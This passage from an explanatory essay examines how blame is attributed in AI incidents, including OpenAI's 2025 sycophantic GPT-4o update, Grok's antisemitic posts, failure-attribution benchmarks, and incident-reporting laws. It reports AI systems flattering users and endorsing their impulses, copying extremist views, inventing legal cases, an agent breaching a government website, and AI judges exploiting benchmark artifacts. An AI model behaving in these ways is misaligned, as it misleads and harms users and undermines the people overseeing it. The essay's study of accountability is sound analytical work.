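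Two features of the method limit what readers can infer about blame from the counts. When a report did not establish whether anyone was hurt, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome. They also looked for the technical or human problem that contributed "most proximally" to the harm, which favors the last contributing problem. A person who spreads a deepfake acts after the company that built the image generator, so user misconduct may look more important than the design choices that made it easy.

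Li and colleagues had only public information and could not examine the components of any system. In their preprint, they described most incidents as "caused by" use-related issues. In the published version, they changed this to "associated with" and called the analysis strictly correlative. The study is therefore good evidence about what gets reported, but it can't establish how often a generator or a selector was at fault.

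Incident reports show that looking for a single culprit is often a mistake. In several incidents, a chatbot invented legal cases and a lawyer or litigant submitted them to a court without checking. Li and colleagues recorded both the invention and the failure to check, and considered both necessary for the harm. They also argue that accountability weakens when a system benefits some people and hurts others, since the victims often have to rely on slow remedies such as lawsuits. They expect that outside bodies will have to reward or require safety work that protects people who never use the product.

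Naming a responsible company may also achieve little. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, could often identify a responsible party but did not find that this had increased accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended on factors such as who had built the technology, who had been harmed and how badly.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

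Companies sometimes publish their own explanations, which can be far more specific than a database entry. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. The updated model praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, about three days after finishing the release, and published a detailed account on May 2.

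OpenAI traced the problem to training, where it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main scorer gives an honest answer 2.0 points and a flattering one 1.5, while the scorer based on users' ratings gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the totals are:

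honest: 2.0 + 0.2w

flattering: 1.5 + 0.9w

The honest answer wins by 0.15 points when the weight w is 0.5, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 when w is 1. The scorers are the same in both cases, and both may be working correctly. The fault lies in the weight, which is the responsibility of whoever combined the scorers.

OpenAI also admitted that its testing had failed. Its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, but some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for flattery, and it launched the model anyway. These admissions are fairly credible because they made the company look worse.

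Outsiders could confirm the flattery while the update was live, and many posted examples. But they could not check OpenAI's explanation, which would have required the reward signals, their weights and the ability to retrain the model without the ratings. OpenAI wrote only that the changes "may have" contributed, and did not publish a comparison that isolated the effect of each one. Because the scorers were used during training, there was also no batch of candidate outputs for an investigator to replay.

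### Grok's abusive posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. Four days later, xAI apologized and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. xAI said the update was active for 16 hours and restored old instructions that made Grok too likely to copy the views in users' posts, including extremist views.

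To find the cause, xAI used a form of replay, running experiments in which it removed parts of the instructions. It identified three passages as responsible. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who were politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

Outsiders could check more of xAI's account than of OpenAI's. Grok's posts were public, and xAI had published the passages it blamed. It had also been posting Grok's standard instructions online since May 2025, so people could see that, on the day of the abuse, it had deleted a line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI blamed different passages in its explanation, from code that outsiders couldn't see, and nobody outside the company could rerun the system as it had been that night.

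The claim that the cause was independent of the language model is also stronger than the experiments could support. If removing the passages stopped the abuse, they were a but-for cause, but the model generated the posts and may have been a but-for cause too. A researcher could test this by giving the same passages and user posts to several other companies' models. If most of them generated civil posts, Grok's model probably contributed, whereas abusive posts from most of them would make xAI's explanation more plausible. Either result would only be suggestive without the rest of the code.

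Neither account describes choosing among several candidates for each reply, so neither documents a best-of-N failure. The two cases would still look much the same in the AI Incident Database's fields, because OpenAI and xAI each developed and deployed their own chatbot. A reader could learn only from the description or the attached reports that one fault was in the training rewards and the other in the instructions.

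### Software that looks for the faulty step

A company with detailed records might use an AI system to find the fault. Researchers have studied this mostly in systems where several AI agents take turns on one task. The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. In the study that introduced it, the best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%.

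Results have improved since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Its software starts where the failure became visible and traces backward through the information that led there. It then works forward, marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It separately looks for agents stuck repeating themselves. This leaves at most four candidates for the decisive step, and a language model judges which correction would have prevented the failure.

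The method found the right step in 32.8% of failures from a hand-built system and 50.0% of those from automatically assembled teams, the best results on both sets. It found the right agent in 74.1% and 66.7%, respectively. Its step results are far above those of the original study but only modestly above those of GraphTracer, another method from 2025, which found the right step in about 28% and 44%. A court could not rely on a method that gets the step wrong at least half the time. The software also predicts the effect of each repair without running it.

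Fuller records make it much easier to find the step responsible for a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with complete logs and working copies of the systems. An AI investigator found the responsible step about 17% of the time when it saw only what each component had written. It succeeded 30.3% of the time when it also had the instructions, inputs and system details, and 33.3% when it could also rerun parts of the system. A news report usually contains even less than what the components wrote.

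The two teams also define responsibility differently. Under Liao and colleagues' definition, G's model would probably be responsible for the patient's injury, because a safe answer at that step would have prevented it. Chen and colleagues move responsibility to a later component if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed, which here would be D's safety filter. S's scorer might not be responsible under either definition, since its job was to rank answers by helpfulness. The software could therefore attribute the injury to different companies on the same facts, depending on which definition its designers had chosen.

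Even experts with full records disagree. Before discussing their answers, the people who labeled the failures in Chen and colleagues' study scored 0.72 for agreement on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

*Who&When Pro* establishes the cause of each failure by experiment rather than opinion. It replays the start of a successful run exactly, then plants an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), a case was kept only if the error turned success into failure, which is in effect a but-for test. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, but planted errors can leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that AI judges trained on the benchmark had learned to notice where one agent's reasoning stopped. These judges beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, then lost up to 99 points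 when the researchers added more reasoning after that place.

Software does better on narrower questions when it can run tests. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, an AI judge examined failed programming tasks by running code and reading error logs, then decided whether the agent or the task was at fault. It agreed with people at a level of 0.833 on a similar scale, compared with 0.929 between people. Weaker models tended to attribute failures to the task when the agent was at fault. A company choosing an automated investigator could unintentionally benefit from such a bias.

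The clinic's assistant has only a few steps, so D can simply replay the saved batch. An AI investigator would be more useful for suggesting which repairs to try.

### What companies have to report

Companies write explanations like OpenAI's and xAI's voluntarily. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, require some reports to governments:

| | AI Act: high-risk systems | AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 |
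|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | The same kinds of serious incident | Certain deaths or injuries from stolen or altered models or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model |
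| Deadline | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Must the report name the failed part? | Not expressly | Not expressly | No |

If the clinic's assistant were a high-risk system, D would have to report the patient's hospital stay if her injury was serious and the assistant had probably caused it. The clinic would have to tell D about any serious incident it discovered. S would have no duty to report, but the Act would require S, as a component supplier, to agree in writing with D on the information and technical access D needs. D could use that agreement to make S help with a replay. If the assistant were a medical device, D would report the injury under the EU's medical device rules instead.

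The Act also requires the provider to investigate. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This rule is valuable for best-of-N systems, because D might otherwise replace the scorer before investigators could test it. However, the duty will probably have little effect until the high-risk rules start, in December 2027 at the earliest.

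G's duty would apply only if its model was among the most capable. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice for such models also promise a root-cause analysis that describes the harmful outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. Of all these requirements, this comes closest to requiring a company to identify which part of the system was responsible. A thorough report could include the fact that a scorer chose the output from 16 candidates, but the code does not specifically require that, and G may not know it.

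The patient's injury would almost certainly fall outside SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A report must include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary each year.

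More reporting laws are likely. In November 2026, Australia's prime minister announced an AI regulator that would require rapid incident reports, according to an entry in the OECD monitor. The announcement came after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. Rapid reporting helps other organizations protect themselves, but the first report will often come before anyone has run a replay. Regulators would need a second report to learn which part of the system failed.

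### What a better report would contain

A useful report could be short. It would not need the patient's question or the text of all 16 answers. With invented results, D's report might look like this:

| Field | D's entry | What others could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | G supplied the generator, S the scorer; D combined them | Which suppliers may need to act |
| N and selection rule | 16; highest score wins | How heavily the system relied on the scorer |
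| Filter decisions | Accepted all 16 | The filter missed the dangerous answer |
| Harmful candidates | 1 of 16, by a pharmacist's count | A random choice would have been safe about 94% of the time |
| Scores | Dangerous answer 9.3; best safe answer 9.1 | The choice was close |
| Versions | Exact versions of the generator, filter and scorer | Whether other customers have the same parts |
| Replay result | Two other scorers chose safe answers; a stricter filter changed nothing | Replacing the scorer would have helped |
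| Certainty | Replay result known; reason for the high score only suspected | How far to trust the explanation |

The last field uses the GMF scheme's distinction between "known" and "potential" causes. This would let D report early without claiming to understand everything and discourage claims as broad as xAI's. D should also state who ran the replay and which parts they left unchanged.

These fields would be much more useful if many companies used them. Suppose clinics report 30 dangerous answers about medicines, from ten different generators, and S's scorer was involved in 24. If S supplies a quarter of all such assistants, we would expect seven or eight by chance. Each clinic might have attributed its own case to bad luck. Regulators would still need to know how many questions each assistant answers, because the assistants that use S's scorer might simply answer more of them.

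The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* would be a sensible place to add the fields, since it is meant to serve many countries. It already has room for technical detail from insiders. According to Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, people from the developer or deployer can describe what they did to stop the harm or reduce the risk. The OECD is also developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, so its monitor could eventually stop depending on journalists.

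If D had saved the batch, a pharmacist could read 16 answers in under an hour, and an engineer could try several scorers in a day or two. That is too much work for every complaint. For a loss like Jake Moffatt's C$650.88, a short form listing the roles, versions and N would be enough, and regulators could reserve the replay for serious injuries and repeated failures.

The larger drawbacks are legal and commercial. D's report could become the patient's best evidence, and S might sue D for blaming its scorer. Detailed scores could also help attackers learn which outputs a scorer rates highly. If every report were public, companies might investigate less or describe the cause as vaguely as possible.

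Confidential reporting could make records of AI incidents more representative. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. It removes names before sharing lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, though not for accidents or crimes. Li and colleagues hope that a confidential AI incident collection being developed by MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, will give a more representative picture than public reports do.

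If D's analysis is kept secret, the patient might never learn that D's own replay had implicated the scorer. A 2005 American law offers a possible compromise. It lets hospitals share safety analyses confidentially with specialist organizations, but does not extend that confidentiality to the original medical records. An AI rule could similarly protect D's written analysis while leaving the batch, scores and versions available to a court. The patient's expert could then run the same replay.

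*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the policy goal and who submits reports as separate parts of the design. This separation is useful here because one system may not serve every purpose. A confidential channel suits near misses, such as the 50 dangerous answers that D's filter stopped. After a serious injury, a regulator should get the full report, the patient should learn that an investigation took place, and a public entry should at least give the roles and versions. S's other customers could then check their own assistants without waiting for a lawsuit.
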